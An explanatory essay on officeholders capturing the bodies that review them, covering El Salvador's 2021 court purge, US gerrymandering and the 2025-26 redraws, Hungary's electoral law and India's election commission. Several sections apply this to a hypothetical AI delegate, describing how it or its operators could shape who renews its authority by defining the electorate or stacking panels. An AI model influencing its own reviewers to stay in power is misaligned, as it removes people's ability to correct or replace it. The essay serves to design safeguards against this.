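# Officeholders who reshape the bodies that decide whether they stay in power, and how to protect an AI delegate's reviewers

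## How those under review can change their reviewers

Officeholders are usually subject to other people's judgment. Voters decide whether to re-elect them, election officials register candidates and count the votes, judges rule on what they may lawfully do, and auditors and investigators report on their conduct. But officeholders tend to have some legal power over these groups. Legislatures draw electoral districts, presidents nominate judges, and ministers set budgets. In many countries, officeholders have used such powers to change who judges them.

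El Salvador went through the whole sequence in a few months. In February 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas ("New Ideas"), won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly, exactly the number of votes needed to remove a Supreme Court judge. On 1 May, in its first session, the new Assembly dismissed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that reviews laws, and swore in replacements within hours. The vote was 64 to 19 with one abstention (PTI, *El Salvador's new assembly votes to oust high chamber judges*, 2021). The dismissed judges had six years left to serve, according to *The Removal of the Constitutional Chamber Justices in El Salvador* (2024) by Merino Menjívar, a constitutional lawyer who once clerked for that chamber. In September the new judges ruled that a sitting president could run for a second consecutive term, which the chamber's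 earlier decisions had barred. Bukele ran in 2024 and won nearly 85% of the valid votes (AP, *El Salvador's ruling party clears the way for Bukele's 3rd term*, 2026).

### Reviewing bodies, composition and capture

The Constitutional Chamber is a reviewing body, meaning a group whose decision, count, ruling or report affects whether an officeholder keeps authority. The incumbent is the person, party or system that now holds the authority under review. A body's composition is who its members are, how many there are, how long they serve and who chose them. A reviewing body is captured when enough members to decide the outcome favour the incumbent for reasons other than the merits.

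The number of friendly members an incumbent needs depends on the voting rule. If a body has *n* members and needs *q* votes to act against the incumbent, *n* − *q* + 1 friendly members can protect the incumbent. On a five-member panel that decides by simple majority, three are enough. The US Senate needs 67 of its 100 members to convict a president after impeachment, so 34 loyal senators are enough. A high threshold for acting against an incumbent therefore makes capture easier, while a high threshold for changing the reviewers makes it harder. In the Salvadoran Assembly of 2021, 29 deputies could have saved the judges, but the opposition mustered only 19.

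The clause about the merits is harder to apply than the arithmetic. A court that rules for the president is not captured if the law supports the president, and outsiders can see how judges vote but not why. Merino Menjívar offers decent evidence against the Salvadoran ruling of September 2021, citing a 2014 judgment in which the same chamber read the ban on re-election strictly, and constitutional provisions that treat alternation in the presidency as essential to the form of government. But courts sometimes overrule themselves for honest reasons. This matters to anyone who has to write a rule, because capture has to be inferred, while a change in the court's membership has a date and a vote count.

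### Four functions of review

Reviewing bodies do four kinds of work.

- Electing: voters, grouped into districts, choose who holds office.
- Administering and counting: an electoral commission registers candidates, runs the election, counts votes or certifies the result.
- Adjudicating: courts decide who may stand, whether a count was lawful and whether an official broke the law.
- Informing: auditors and investigators establish what the incumbent did. In the United States this includes inspectors general, officials inside government agencies who audit and investigate their own agency and report to both its head and Congress.

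Usually, only an election removes an officeholder directly. One exception came in April 2025, when South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol, though it could do so only because the legislature had impeached him first. Commissions, courts and inspectors matter mainly because they decide whether an election, a ruling or an impeachment can remove anyone. For example, someone has to collect the evidence for an impeachment, and someone has to decide whose names go on a ballot.

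Bukele's judges let him stand for re-election, and the voters kept him in office. His third candidacy also needed approval before going to the voters. The country's electoral tribunal made it official in November 2026, as 14ymedio's *El Tribunal Supremo oficializa la candidatura de Bukele* (2026) reported, and the vote is on 28 February 2027. El Salvador's constitution protected alternation in the presidency with an "eternity clause", a provision that the legislature may not amend, and until 2025 anyone who promoted a president's re-election could lose their political rights. A term limit exists to withhold one option from a satisfied majority, so even if the voters are the most important reviewers and nobody interfered with them, only judges could enforce the limit.

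### The levers on composition

An incumbent who wants different reviewers has eight main ways to get them:

- Redraw the electorate. In June 2023, eight months before an election, El Salvador's Assembly cut its own size from 84 seats to 60; the opposition also complains of a distribution of districts that favours the governing party, according to la diaria's *Nayib Bukele fue ratificado como candidato a un tercer mandato* (2026).
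- Change who appoints. Until 2026 the three parties with the most votes nominated three of the five members of El Salvador's electoral tribunal; a constitutional reform replaced those nominations with a "general and public process", and the Assembly still makes the final choice.
- Add or cut seats. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for the power to add up to six justices to the nine on the US Supreme Court.
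- Shorten terms. In 2012 Hungary lowered the compulsory retirement age of its judges from 70 to 62.
- Dismiss members. Minutes after removing the judges, the Salvadoran Assembly also replaced the attorney general, as Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo report in *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General*.
- Leave seats vacant. The US Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members for most decisions, and in September 2019 unfilled vacancies left it with three.
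- Withhold funds or a quorum. In December 2015 Poland's parliament required 13 of the Constitutional Tribunal's 15 judges for a full bench, while a dispute over appointments left the tribunal with fewer than that.
- Rewrite the founding rules. In July 2025 the Salvadoran Assembly passed and ratified a constitutional reform in a single sitting without prior debate, according to Semana's *¿Bukele para siempre?*; it abolished the limits on presidential re-election, lengthened the term from five years to six and ended the second round of voting.

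Half of these examples come from one country, under one governing party, over about five years. The methods are partly substitutes for each other, and a large enough majority can use most of them. For instance, a ban on dismissals doesn't stop an incumbent from leaving a seat empty. Vacancies are also hard to design against because the incumbent need not do anything, so there is no decision for a court to strike down.

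### Why an incumbent would change the reviewers

Some officeholders go after their reviewers because they expect to fail the review, but that explanation fits El Salvador badly. Bukele's obstacle was a legal limit, which good performance could not lift. He had little to fear from voters. A university poll cited by la diaria gave him 87.8% approval after seven years in power, and government statistics cited by AP put homicides at 82 in 2025, against 6,656 in 2015, four years before he took office.

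The Constitutional Chamber had also been blocking the government's policies. In June 2020 it struck down ten of the executive's pandemic decrees, ruling that suspending fundamental rights required a properly adopted state of exception. Bukele said repeatedly that he would not comply with its rulings. A government facing such a court can give up the policies it objects to, or keep them by changing the court.

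Changing the court also lasts longer than performing well. An incumbent has to perform well again before every review, and a recession or an epidemic can undo the effort. Supreme Court judges in El Salvador serve nine years, and the presidential term was then five, so one appointment could outlast a full presidential term and would affect every case in between. The Assembly made the change in one evening, and the political damage was modest. International bodies condemned the dismissals, but voters re-elected Bukele by a landslide three years later. Manuel Camilo González, a political analyst whom Semana interviewed, thinks the change may still hurt Bukele if a long stay in power leaves him to answer for the country's economic problems. Even if he is right, an incumbent will often choose a certain gain now despite possible harm a decade later.

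Incumbents can also have a less cynical motive for replacing their reviewers, because their opponents often chose those reviewers. Nuevas Ideas campaigned in 2021 on a "house cleaning" of officials whom the previous Assembly had appointed. To party members, replacing those judges could look like freeing the court from capture.

### Why intent is hard to prove

That possibility makes these cases hard to judge from outside. Most changes of this kind come with a neutral reason. Governing-party deputies defended the removal of the judges by saying the court had put private interests above public health, PTI reported, while the opposition called it a power grab, and the vote fits both descriptions.

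The deputies also had a legal text on their side. Article 186 of the constitution lets the Assembly remove Supreme Court judges by a two-thirds vote, for causes established by law. Hernández (2021), in *The Mass Removal of Constitutional Judges in El Salvador*, accepts that this is a sound argument from a strictly formal point of view, and then raises four objections to it:

- No law had ever set out the causes for removal, so the Assembly had no lawful ground to apply.
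- Disagreement with a judge's rulings is not wrongdoing, and disagreement was all that the Assembly alleged.
- The judges had no hearing.
- The pandemic ruling was ordinary by international standards, since courts elsewhere had reviewed emergency measures in much the same way.

None of these objections depends on what the deputies wanted, and one can check them all against the record of a single night. The same is true of the standard applied in the International Commission of Jurists' *summary dismissal of judges is a blow to the Rule of Law* (2021). The Commission, an association of lawyers that monitors judicial independence, holds that a state may dismiss judges only for incapacity or for behaviour that makes them unfit for office, and it found the Assembly's allegations vague.

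At 8:20 that evening, the dismissed judges issued a ruling on their own initiative, concluding that the president's real aim was to suppress the last counterweight to his power. The Assembly ignored it. The re-election ruling four months later makes their reading look much stronger, but nobody could have cited it on 1 May. Even with hindsight the proof is incomplete, because the sixty-four deputies who voted for the removal came from four parties and may not have shared a motive. Some of them may well have believed that the court was endangering lives.

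The government presents the later reforms as a response to the popular will, and Bukele has argued that 90% of developed countries allow the indefinite re-election of their head of government. The comparison has some merit, since many established democracies have no term limit for prime ministers, but parliament can dismiss most of those prime ministers at any time. His argument also defends the content of the new rule, while much of the complaint is about who changed the rule and when.

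Some circumstantial tests can raise or lower suspicion, though a court that requires proof may still find them insufficient. One is whether the stated reason covers everything the incumbent did. The pandemic rulings, for example, do not explain the replacement of the attorney general, which needed a separate justification. Other tests are whether the change reaches sitting members or only their successors, and whether it takes effect before the incumbent's own next review, since a reformer with honest aims can usually wait.

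This suggests that the party under review should be barred from changing its reviewers at all, whatever its motive. If a rule bars only changes made for a bad reason, the incumbent can dispute the reason, and will often win. A complete bar also blocks honest reforms, including the replacement of corrupt reviewers, unless some other party has the power to make them.

### From officeholders to AI delegates

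An AI delegate is an AI system given authority to act for people for a set period, after which they decide whether to renew that authority. Its reviewing bodies are the people who make that decision and anyone who counts, adjudicates or reports for them. The design question is which protections would stop the delegate from influencing who judges it.

There is little record of AI systems holding renewable public authority. The nearest case is probably Diella, a virtual "minister" that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, unveiled on 11 September 2025 to oversee public procurement. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, described the move as the first appointment of an AI system to a cabinet. But Rama said his government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde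 inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition members of parliament to annul the decrees behind the appointment of Diella, the country's virtual minister. The case failed largely on standing and jurisdiction, but the judges added that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). In the full reasoning, published a month later, they described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. Responsibility stays with the human official who holds the power by law, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për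 shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

Diella is therefore not an AI delegate in the sense defined above. It has no term of office and nobody votes on its renewal. Because the court saw no officeholder, it held that the constitutional rules on eligibility and incompatible functions do not apply to Diella. In Albania, at least, those safeguards would not apply to a real AI delegate by default, so somebody would have to write them.

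The remaining evidence comes from human cases, by analogy. They can show which arrangements held and which gave way when a party with real power pushed against them, but not how often an AI system would push or whether it would want to keep its authority at all. Other parties also have an interest in the system's renewal. Digi24 reports that Albanian prosecutors placed the head and deputy head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest, on accusations that include rigging public tenders. These are accusations, not findings. But an AI delegate will always have people who build it, run it and profit from its renewal, and they can use every method listed above without the system's help.

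## Who votes: drawing and redrawing electoral districts

A governing party cannot dismiss voters the way El Salvador's dismissed a court in one evening, but it can sometimes decide which voters choose which legislator. When legislators represent separate districts, the boundaries can change who wins even though everybody keeps their vote. In most US states, the legislature draws the districts for the US House of Representatives, which has 435 members, one from each district. The majority party in the legislature therefore draws the lines for contests in which its own candidates are running.

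### Cracking and packing

Gerrymanders combine two techniques. Cracking splits the other party's supporters among several districts so that they fall short of a majority in each. Packing crowds them into a few districts, which they win by far more votes than they need, and leaves few of them elsewhere. For example, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2022) found in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* that the Texas legislature's map after the 2020 census packed Democrats into four Houston-area districts and made two others there far safer for Republicans.

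In an invented state with ten districts of 100 voters each, 550 of the 1,000 voters (55%) support party A, which draws the map. A could draw a thin map, with 55 of its supporters in every district, and win all ten seats by narrow majorities. Or it could draw a safe map, with 61 supporters in each of seven districts and 41 in each of the other three (7 × 61 + 3 × 41 = 550), and win only seven seats.

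Now suppose that before the next election six in every hundred voters in each district switch from party A to party B, so that A's statewide share falls to 49%. On the thin map A has 49 votes in every district and loses all ten. On the safe map it has 55 votes in each of its seven strongholds and keeps all seven seats, although most voters now prefer B. A loses every seat on the thin map once the swing passes five points, but keeps its seven seats on the safe map until the swing passes eleven.

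A party that draws its own districts has to choose a map somewhere between these two, and the best choice depends on how far voters might move. The safe map gives A fewer seats at first, but it is the worse one for anyone who wants elections to work as a review, because the legislature did not change when voters turned against A.

### The efficiency gap

The efficiency gap, which the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos and the political scientist Eric McGhee set out in 2015, is probably the best-known measure of a gerrymander. It is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all the votes cast. A vote is wasted if it goes to a losing candidate, or to a winner who already has the half of the votes needed to win.

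On the thin map, A wastes 5 votes in each district, or 50 in total, and B wastes all 450 of its votes. The gap is (450 − 50) / 1,000, or 40% in A's favour. On the safe map, A wastes 11 votes in each of its seven wins and 41 in each of its three losses, for a total of 200. B wastes 39 votes in each of its seven losses and 9 in each of its three wins, for a total of 300. The gap is 10% in A's favour.

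| | Thin map | Safe map |
|---|---|---|
| A's share in each district | 55% in all ten | 61% in seven, 41% in three |
| Seats for A | 10 | 7 |
| Efficiency gap | 40% in A's favour | 10% in A's favour |
| Seats for A after a six-point swing to B | 0 | 7 |
| Efficiency gap after the swing | 48% in B's favour | 22% in A's favour |

When turnout is equal in every district, the calculation reduces to a short formula:

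gap = (A's seat share − 50%) − 2 × (A's vote share − 50%)

So a gap of zero does not mean proportional representation. With 55% of the votes, A would need 60% of the seats for a gap of zero, because the measure includes a seat bonus for the winner. The gap also depends heavily on which election is used to measure it. Before the swing, the thin map looks four times as biased as the safe map, and after the swing it looks heavily biased towards B, although the district lines are the same.

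Geography causes a more serious problem. If supporters of the two parties were evenly mixed across the state, every possible map would be the thin map, and the gap would be 40% without any gerrymandering. Something like this seems to happen in Massachusetts. An Associated Press analysis, *AP analysis shows Texas and California redistricting efforts could mess with rare* (WTOP, 2025), found that Democrats won about two more seats there in the 2024 House elections than their vote share would predict. But Kenny and colleagues found that the state's districts behave much like neutral ones. Republicans there are probably spread too evenly to form a majority in any district. The largest surplus in the AP analysis was about six seats for the Democrats in California, where an independent citizens' commission had drawn the lines. Identifying a gerrymander from a lopsided result therefore requires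 some idea of what a neutral map would have produced.

### Simulated maps as a neutral baseline

Researchers now estimate that neutral result by having a computer draw thousands of maps. Kenny and colleagues used 5,000 simulated plans per state. These plans follow the state's legal requirements, such as equal population, compactness and limits on splitting counties, without seeking an advantage for either party. The algorithm starts with many blank maps of the state and draws one district at random on each. It discards the maps whose new district has the wrong population, weights the rest by how well they fit the state's rules, and repeats the process until every map is fully divided into districts.

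The researchers then estimated how many seats each party would win under each plan. They used precinct results from the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, and added random national and local swings of the size seen in past House elections. If the real map favours a party more than almost all the simulated maps do, neither the state's geography nor its rules can explain the difference.

For the maps drawn after the 2020 census, the real plan differed detectably from the neutral plans in 20 of the 44 states with more than one district. Texas's map gave Republicans about two extra seats and Florida's slightly fewer, while Illinois's gave Democrats slightly less than two. Nationally, these effects added up to 8.6 seats for Republicans and 6.2 for Democrats, a net Republican gain of about 2.3 of the chamber's 435 seats.

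The effects on competition did not cancel out in the same way, because safe seats for either party add to the total. Only 34 districts were highly competitive under the real maps, compared with 50 under the neutral maps. A district counted as highly competitive if each party's expected vote share was between 47.5% and 52.5%. With fewer competitive districts, shifts in the national vote changed fewer House seats. Each additional percentage point won a party an average of 7.8 seats under the real maps, compared with 9.2 under the neutral maps.

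The long decline in competition is mainly due to changes in where each party's voters live, rather than to mapmakers. Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, ran the same kind of simulation on the maps of the previous decade. Between the two rounds, the number of competitive seats in the neutral maps fell by about 17, from 67 to 50, as cities became more Democratic and the countryside more Republican. Gerrymandering removed roughly 20 competitive seats in the earlier round and 16 in the later one. They also found that mapmakers often counteracted the partisan effects of geographic change. Texas, where geographic change favoured the Democrats most, had the largest increase in Republican bias.

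The method takes each state's rules as given, so if a legislature writes a biased rule, the simulated maps inherit the bias. It measures a map's effects and cannot show what the mapmakers intended. Using an outside mapmaker also doesn't guarantee a result in the middle of the neutral range. Kenny and colleagues found detectable partisan effects in maps from courts in Pennsylvania and North Carolina and from Michigan's commission, though they do not call these gerrymanders, because no party drew them. Still, a neutral baseline lets a judge examine more than legislators' motives.

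### Protecting a party and protecting its members

A party wants as many seats as possible, while each of its sitting members wants a safe seat. These aims conflict because a party that tries to win an extra district usually has to move supporters out of the districts of members who already have plenty.

Incumbents in both parties sometimes get the map they want. In 2001 California's legislature drew a map that suited sitting members of both parties, and in the next five House elections only one of the state's 53 seats changed party. The same may be happening nationally to a lesser degree. Jasny and colleagues found that the maps drawn after 2020 contained 42 more safe seats than the neutral maps, counting a seat as safe if one party was expected to win it by at least 20 points. Kenny and colleagues found more very safe Republican seats than expected and fewer that only leaned Republican.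 Both findings are consistent with mapmakers protecting individual incumbents, but a cautious party might draw the same map to protect its majority.

A safe seat also changes which voters review the member. When one party is sure to win the general election, its primary decides who holds the seat, so the member has more reason to please primary voters than the district as a whole.

In 2025, Republican legislators in North Carolina put their party's interests ahead of an incumbent's. To unseat Don Davis, the Democrat in the 1st district, they moved Republican-leaning counties into it from the neighbouring 3rd, held by Republican Greg Murphy. Davis won anyway, and Murphy lost his seat, trailing by 293 votes after officials had counted the provisional ballots. The counties moved out of his district favoured the Republican candidate in the 1st by 18,023 votes, according to WHQR's *With Democrat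 Raymond Smith winning NC-3, experts say NC GOP map is* (2026). Incumbency and candidate quality prevent an exact comparison, but Murphy would very likely have kept his seat under the old map.

A Texas case suggests that incumbents need voters who know them as well as voters who favor their party. Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* reports that Monica De La Cruz, a Republican, ran in a redrawn district with the same share of Trump voters as before, but about three in five of its voting-age residents were new to her. She lost, though the new boundaries may explain only part of the defeat, because her opponent was a well-known musician and Hispanic voters were moving away from Republicans nationally.

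### What US law allows

People argued about what the deputies in El Salvador had really wanted after the dismissals, but the North Carolina legislators stated their purpose openly. Ralph Hise, a state senator, told a committee at a public hearing that the map "should perform to elect 11 Republicans" from 14 districts. His admission did not hurt his party in federal court.

In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), a case about maps in North Carolina and Maryland, the US Supreme Court held five to four that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. The majority accepted that extreme gerrymandering is incompatible with democratic principles, but saw no workable legal standard for deciding how much partisanship is too much. State courts may still apply state law to such claims, and some do so forcefully.

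Race remained a separate matter. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, states sometimes had to draw districts in which minority voters could elect the candidates they preferred. According to CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Louisiana v. Callais* in April 2026 that complying with Section 2 of the act could not justify Louisiana's use of race in drawing its House districts. Republican legislatures in Louisiana, Alabama and Tennessee then redrew their maps in time for November.

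The two rulings reinforce each other. Black voters in the South mostly support Democrats, so a legislature that breaks up a majority-Black district usually also removes a Democratic seat. The legislature can then say its aim was partisan, and *Rucho* bars federal courts from deciding claims of partisan gerrymandering.

### The redraws of 2025 and 2026

States normally redraw their House districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025, President Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw theirs early to gain five seats. Republicans held a narrow House majority, and the president's party had lost House seats in every midterm election for two decades. Texas adopted its new map in August, and other states followed.

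According to WTOP's *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats hoped to gain up to six from new maps in two. About two in five US residents lived in a state with new districts. The reasons for redrawing varied somewhat. California's Democrats were retaliating against Texas, and the state's voters approved their map to replace the citizens' commission's map. A judge imposed Utah's map after a lawsuit. Ohio's constitution required a new map anyway, and that map moved two Democratic districts towards the Republicans but a third towards the Democrats, according to Cameron's *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (2026). Florida's Republican chairman said the new lines reflected population changes since 2020.

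Some politicians refused to take part. Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois turned down their parties' requests, and state senates in Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland rejected maps that their lower houses had passed. Virginia's Supreme Court threw out a voter-approved map that could have given Democrats four more seats.

The table gives the outcomes as of mid-November 2026. The Texas totals come from CBS News' *Challenges may lie ahead for Republicans after redistricting in Texas backfires*.

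| State | Who redrew the map | Gain sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republican legislature | 5 Republican | One target won; Republicans hold 24 of 38 seats, down from 25 |
| Florida | Republican governor and legislature | 4 Republican | No net gain |
| Ohio | Commission with a Republican majority | 2 Republican | Both targeted Democrats won; Republicans fell from 10 seats to about 7 |
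| North Carolina | Republican legislature | 1 Republican | Target lost; Republicans fell from 10 seats to 3 |
| Missouri | Republican legislature | 1 Republican | Courts blocked the map; Democrats gained a seat on the old lines |
| Tennessee | Republican legislature | 1 Republican | Target won by about 2,500 votes |
| Alabama | Republican legislature | 1 Republican | Target lost |
| Louisiana | Republican legislature | 1 Republican | Runoff pending |
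| California | Democratic legislature, with voters' approval | 5 Democratic | Democrats rose from 43 seats to about 48 |
| Utah | State court | 1 Democratic | Target won |

Democrats won at least 257 seats in the House, their highest total since 2008. The Republican mapmakers had not been especially reckless by ordinary standards. Trump would have won more than 54% of the 2024 vote in all but one of the revamped districts, according to AP estimates cited by Boston 25 News. That is close to party A's 55% on the thin map, and the national swing in 2026 was large enough to overcome such a margin. Even in the Tennessee district, which Trump had carried by 21 points, the Republican won by little more than one point.

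Republicans in Indiana and South Carolina may have been lucky that their colleagues rejected new district maps. The Cook Political Report, a non-partisan election forecaster, found that those maps might have given Democrats as many as eight of Indiana's nine seats and six of South Carolina's seven (Hunt, 2026, *Republican gerrymandering worked pretty well in Texas and Florida*). Democrats won three seats in Indiana under the old map.

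### Whether the redraws backfired

Political scientists call a gerrymander that ends up helping the other side a "dummymander," and many commentators applied the word to the whole Republican effort. The day after the vote, Bisognano (2026), in *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump's Gerrymandering Scheme*, claimed that Republicans had made no gains in any state where they redrew the map. Bisognano runs the Democratic Party's redistricting committee and was working from early counts. In a later, more independent tally, quoted in Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026), CNN's Aaron Blake found that Republicans had won two of the 15 districts they tried to gain, with the Louisiana runoff still to come. (There were originally 16 targets, but Missouri's map was blocked.) Blake also concluded that the party had lost seats overall because of the redraws.

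Four days after Blake, Rakich, a reporter at the non-partisan election news site Votebeat, reached a different conclusion. In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, Rakich (2026) estimated that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps.

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the writers are making different comparisons. The figure of two wins out of 15 measures the result against a target, while Rakich compares it with what the old districts would have produced in the same election. Suppose that party A holds ten seats on the thin map, fears a swing, and switches to a safer map that it hopes will save eight. It then wins seven. A has lost three seats and missed its target by one, but the old map would have left it with none.

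Texas and Florida probably fit this description. Hunt, a political scientist, points out that Republicans there failed to win most of the districts they targeted, but their delegations barely shrank because so many of their other districts stayed safe through a Democratic landslide. Before the election, Kosuke Imai, who worked on the simulations above, predicted in Cameron's article that Republicans would do worse without the redrawn maps.

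The remaining disagreement is whether the redraws lost Republicans seats overall, as Blake says, or gained them some, as Rakich says. It depends largely on North Carolina, where Blake blames the new map for at least half a dozen Republican losses. But WHQR reports that the 2025 redraw changed only the 1st and 3rd districts. Republicans lost their other seats on lines that the legislature drew in 2023 and that were also part of the 2024 map. The 2025 redraw therefore probably lost the party one seat in North Carolina, Murphy's, which makes Rakich's conclusion more convincing. A critic could still call the 2023 map a dummymander (a gerrymander that backfires on the party that drew it), but that is a judgment about an earlier decision.

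Rakich's estimate is probably right about the direction of the effect but less reliable about its size, because nobody can observe the election that the old maps would have produced. Different candidates might have run, and members such as De La Cruz would have faced voters who knew them. Hunt thinks Ohio's new map could have left the state's delegation more Democratic than the old one would have.

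The new lines may also help Republicans in a more ordinary year. The Downballot, a newsletter that supports Democrats, calculates in *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet* that Trump would have carried 234 districts under the 2026 maps, against 230 under the 2024 ones. The increase is smaller than the gains Republicans hoped for, partly because several of the Democrats they targeted already represented districts that Trump had won. But Republicans lost the power to pass new maps in seven states, and Democrats gained the power to redraw five. Maryland's voters also removed limits on redistricting from their state constitution, so Democrats, who gained from the backlash, may well redraw districts to their own advantage in 2028.

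### Hungary's electoral law

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, changed the formula that turns votes into seats as well as the districts. It won about 53% of the party-list vote in 2010 and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. Its 2011 electoral law cut parliament from 386 members to 199 and raised the share elected in single-member districts from 46% to 53%. The law also drew new districts, which only a two-thirds majority could change, and abolished the second round of voting, in which opponents of the leading candidate could combine.

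The law also changed how votes in the districts affect the remaining seats, which parties win through national lists. Hungary already added votes for losing district candidates to their parties' list totals, which softened the effect of winner-takes-all contests. The new law also added winning candidates' surplus votes to their parties' totals. If a winning candidate had 20,000 votes and the runner-up 12,000, the winner's party could add 7,999 votes to its list, one less than the margin. A party that won nearly all the districts would therefore do better on the lists as well.

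In 2014 Fidesz's share of the list vote fell to about 45%, but it won 96 of the 106 districts and 133 of the 199 seats, exactly the number needed for a two-thirds majority. It won some of these seats because a left-wing alliance and the far-right party Jobbik split the opposition vote. The old second round would have given those voters a chance to regroup. Fidesz also had no seat to spare, so if the winners' bonus gave it even one extra list seat, it needed the bonus to keep its supermajority.

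Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats again in 2018 and 2022. In December 2024 its majority redrew the districts once more, removing two from Budapest, where the opposition was strong, and adding two in the surrounding county. That county's population had grown, which gave the majority a defensible reason for the change.

In April 2026 most of the opposition vote went to a single party, Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. Tisza won a little over half of the list vote but more than the two-thirds of seats needed to rewrite the electoral law. The formula had always favoured the largest party, which was now Tisza rather than Fidesz.

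The 2011 law helped Fidesz win supermajorities in three elections, which gave it twelve more years in government, so passing it was not a miscalculation. Most officeholders would accept such a rule even if it might hurt them in the fourth election.

### Who should define the electorate

These cases give no reason to rely on backfires as a safeguard. Voters removed both the Republican majority and Fidesz in 2026, but they needed a landslide in the first case and a unified opposition in the second. A review that works only when the reviewers are overwhelmingly hostile has lost much of its value, because the case for removing most incumbents who deserve to lose will be less clear-cut.

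The rule against incumbents changing their own reviewers should therefore also cover who votes and how voters are grouped. In the simulations, bias mostly favours whichever party controls how districts are drawn. Some US states have given this job to citizens' commissions, which leaves open who chooses the commissioners. In many states, redrawing districts only once a decade was a custom rather than a law, and it did not hold once a president wanted more seats. A binding rule would fix the boundaries before a term begins and prohibit changes until after the review.

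A designer who starts from scratch can also remove some of the boundaries. Cracking and packing work only where voters are divided into groups and the majority in each group wins everything. If all votes go into a single count, there are no lines to move. Jasny and colleagues suggest proportional representation or districts that elect several members for similar reasons. The counting formula needs the same protection as the map, as Hungary shows.

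Even when all votes are counted in a single pool, someone must decide who belongs to it, and for an AI delegate that may be the easiest thing to manipulate. If the system's current users decide whether to renew its authority, people who quit because it served them badly cannot vote, and the company that runs it can shape the rest of the electorate by deciding who counts as an active user. A better pool would include everyone the delegate's decisions affected during the term, with the list fixed at the start and kept by someone with no stake in renewal. People who become affected later would need a separate rule, also set at the start.

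The simulation method also works for panels of reviewers. If a panel is supposed to represent a pool, an auditor can draw thousands of simulated panels from that pool at random and check whether the real one is unusually favourable to the delegate. The auditor doesn't have to prove intent. But the comparison is only as neutral as the pool, just as simulated districts inherit any bias in a state's districting rules. If the company has already excluded dissatisfied users from it, the real panel will look normal.

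## Who appoints: electoral commissions and their capture

In most countries an electoral commission runs elections. An incumbent who chooses its members can influence the result even when district boundaries are fixed and the counting formula is protected.

### Six appointment formulas

Countries have six main ways of appointing the people who run elections, and many countries combine two or more.

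| Formula | Who can block an appointment | Who can dominate | What happens on deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ministry (Denmark) | Nobody outside the government | The governing party, unless civil servants resist | No deadlock, because the minister decides |
| Executive appointment (India before 2023) | Nobody | The head of government | No deadlock, but the executive can leave seats empty |
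| Party balance (US Federal Election Commission) | Whoever nominates or confirms members | With an even split, neither party; with an odd number of seats, usually the appointer's party | An evenly split commission cannot act on questions that divide the parties |
| Legislative supermajority (Mexico) | Any group large enough to deny the supermajority | A party that wins a supermajority alone | Seats stay empty, or a fallback appointer fills them |
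| Mixed panel with a judge (India for part of 2023) | No single member, if the panel decides by majority | Whoever can count on most of the panel | Rare under majority voting |
| Expert or civil-society nomination (Venezuela, on paper) | The nominating groups, by withholding names | Whoever accredits those groups or picks from their lists | Depends on who makes the final choice |

A country with a weak appointment formula can still hold good elections. In Denmark a ministry organises the vote, and few people dispute the results. But the formula matters most when somebody wants to abuse it, and India, Venezuela and North Carolina each provide a test of a different one.

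### India: one seat on a three-member panel

India's Election Commission, made up of a chief commissioner and two other commissioners, runs national and state elections. Under the constitution, the president appoints them, subject to any law that Parliament makes. For decades Parliament made no such law, and the president followed the cabinet's advice, as PRS Legislative Research's *A law passed by Parliament could help improve Supreme Court's Election Commission* explains.

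In March 2023 five judges of India's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Anoop Baranwal v. Union of India* that appointments to the Election Commission could not remain under the executive's exclusive control. They created a selection panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition in the lower house and the Chief Justice. The panel was to advise the president only until Parliament passed a law, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Election Commission Appointments*.

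India's Parliament passed a law on appointing election commissioners in December 2023. The Act kept the selection panel at three members but gave the Chief Justice's seat to a cabinet minister whom the prime minister chooses. The panel decides by majority, so the government can now make appointments with its own two votes, whereas the prime minister previously needed the support of either the opposition leader or the Chief Justice. Justice Dipankar Datta, one of the judges who later heard the challenge to the Act, observed that such a minister "cannot be expected to defy his own nominator" and called the opposition leader's presence "largely ornamental" (The Indian Express' *Why is the 2023 Election Commissioner appointment law controversial*).

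The opposition leader may have even less influence than one vote in three suggests. Lawyers challenging the Act say the leader merely receives a large pool of names, according to Business Standard's *SC questions whether courts can direct Parliament on EC panel law*. India TV's *Supreme Court constitutes 5-judge bench to hear pleas challenging 2023 law* (2026) reports that, under the Act, a vacancy on the panel does not by itself invalidate an appointment. That clause stops the opposition from blocking appointments by boycotting the panel, but it could let the government proceed while the opposition's seat is empty.

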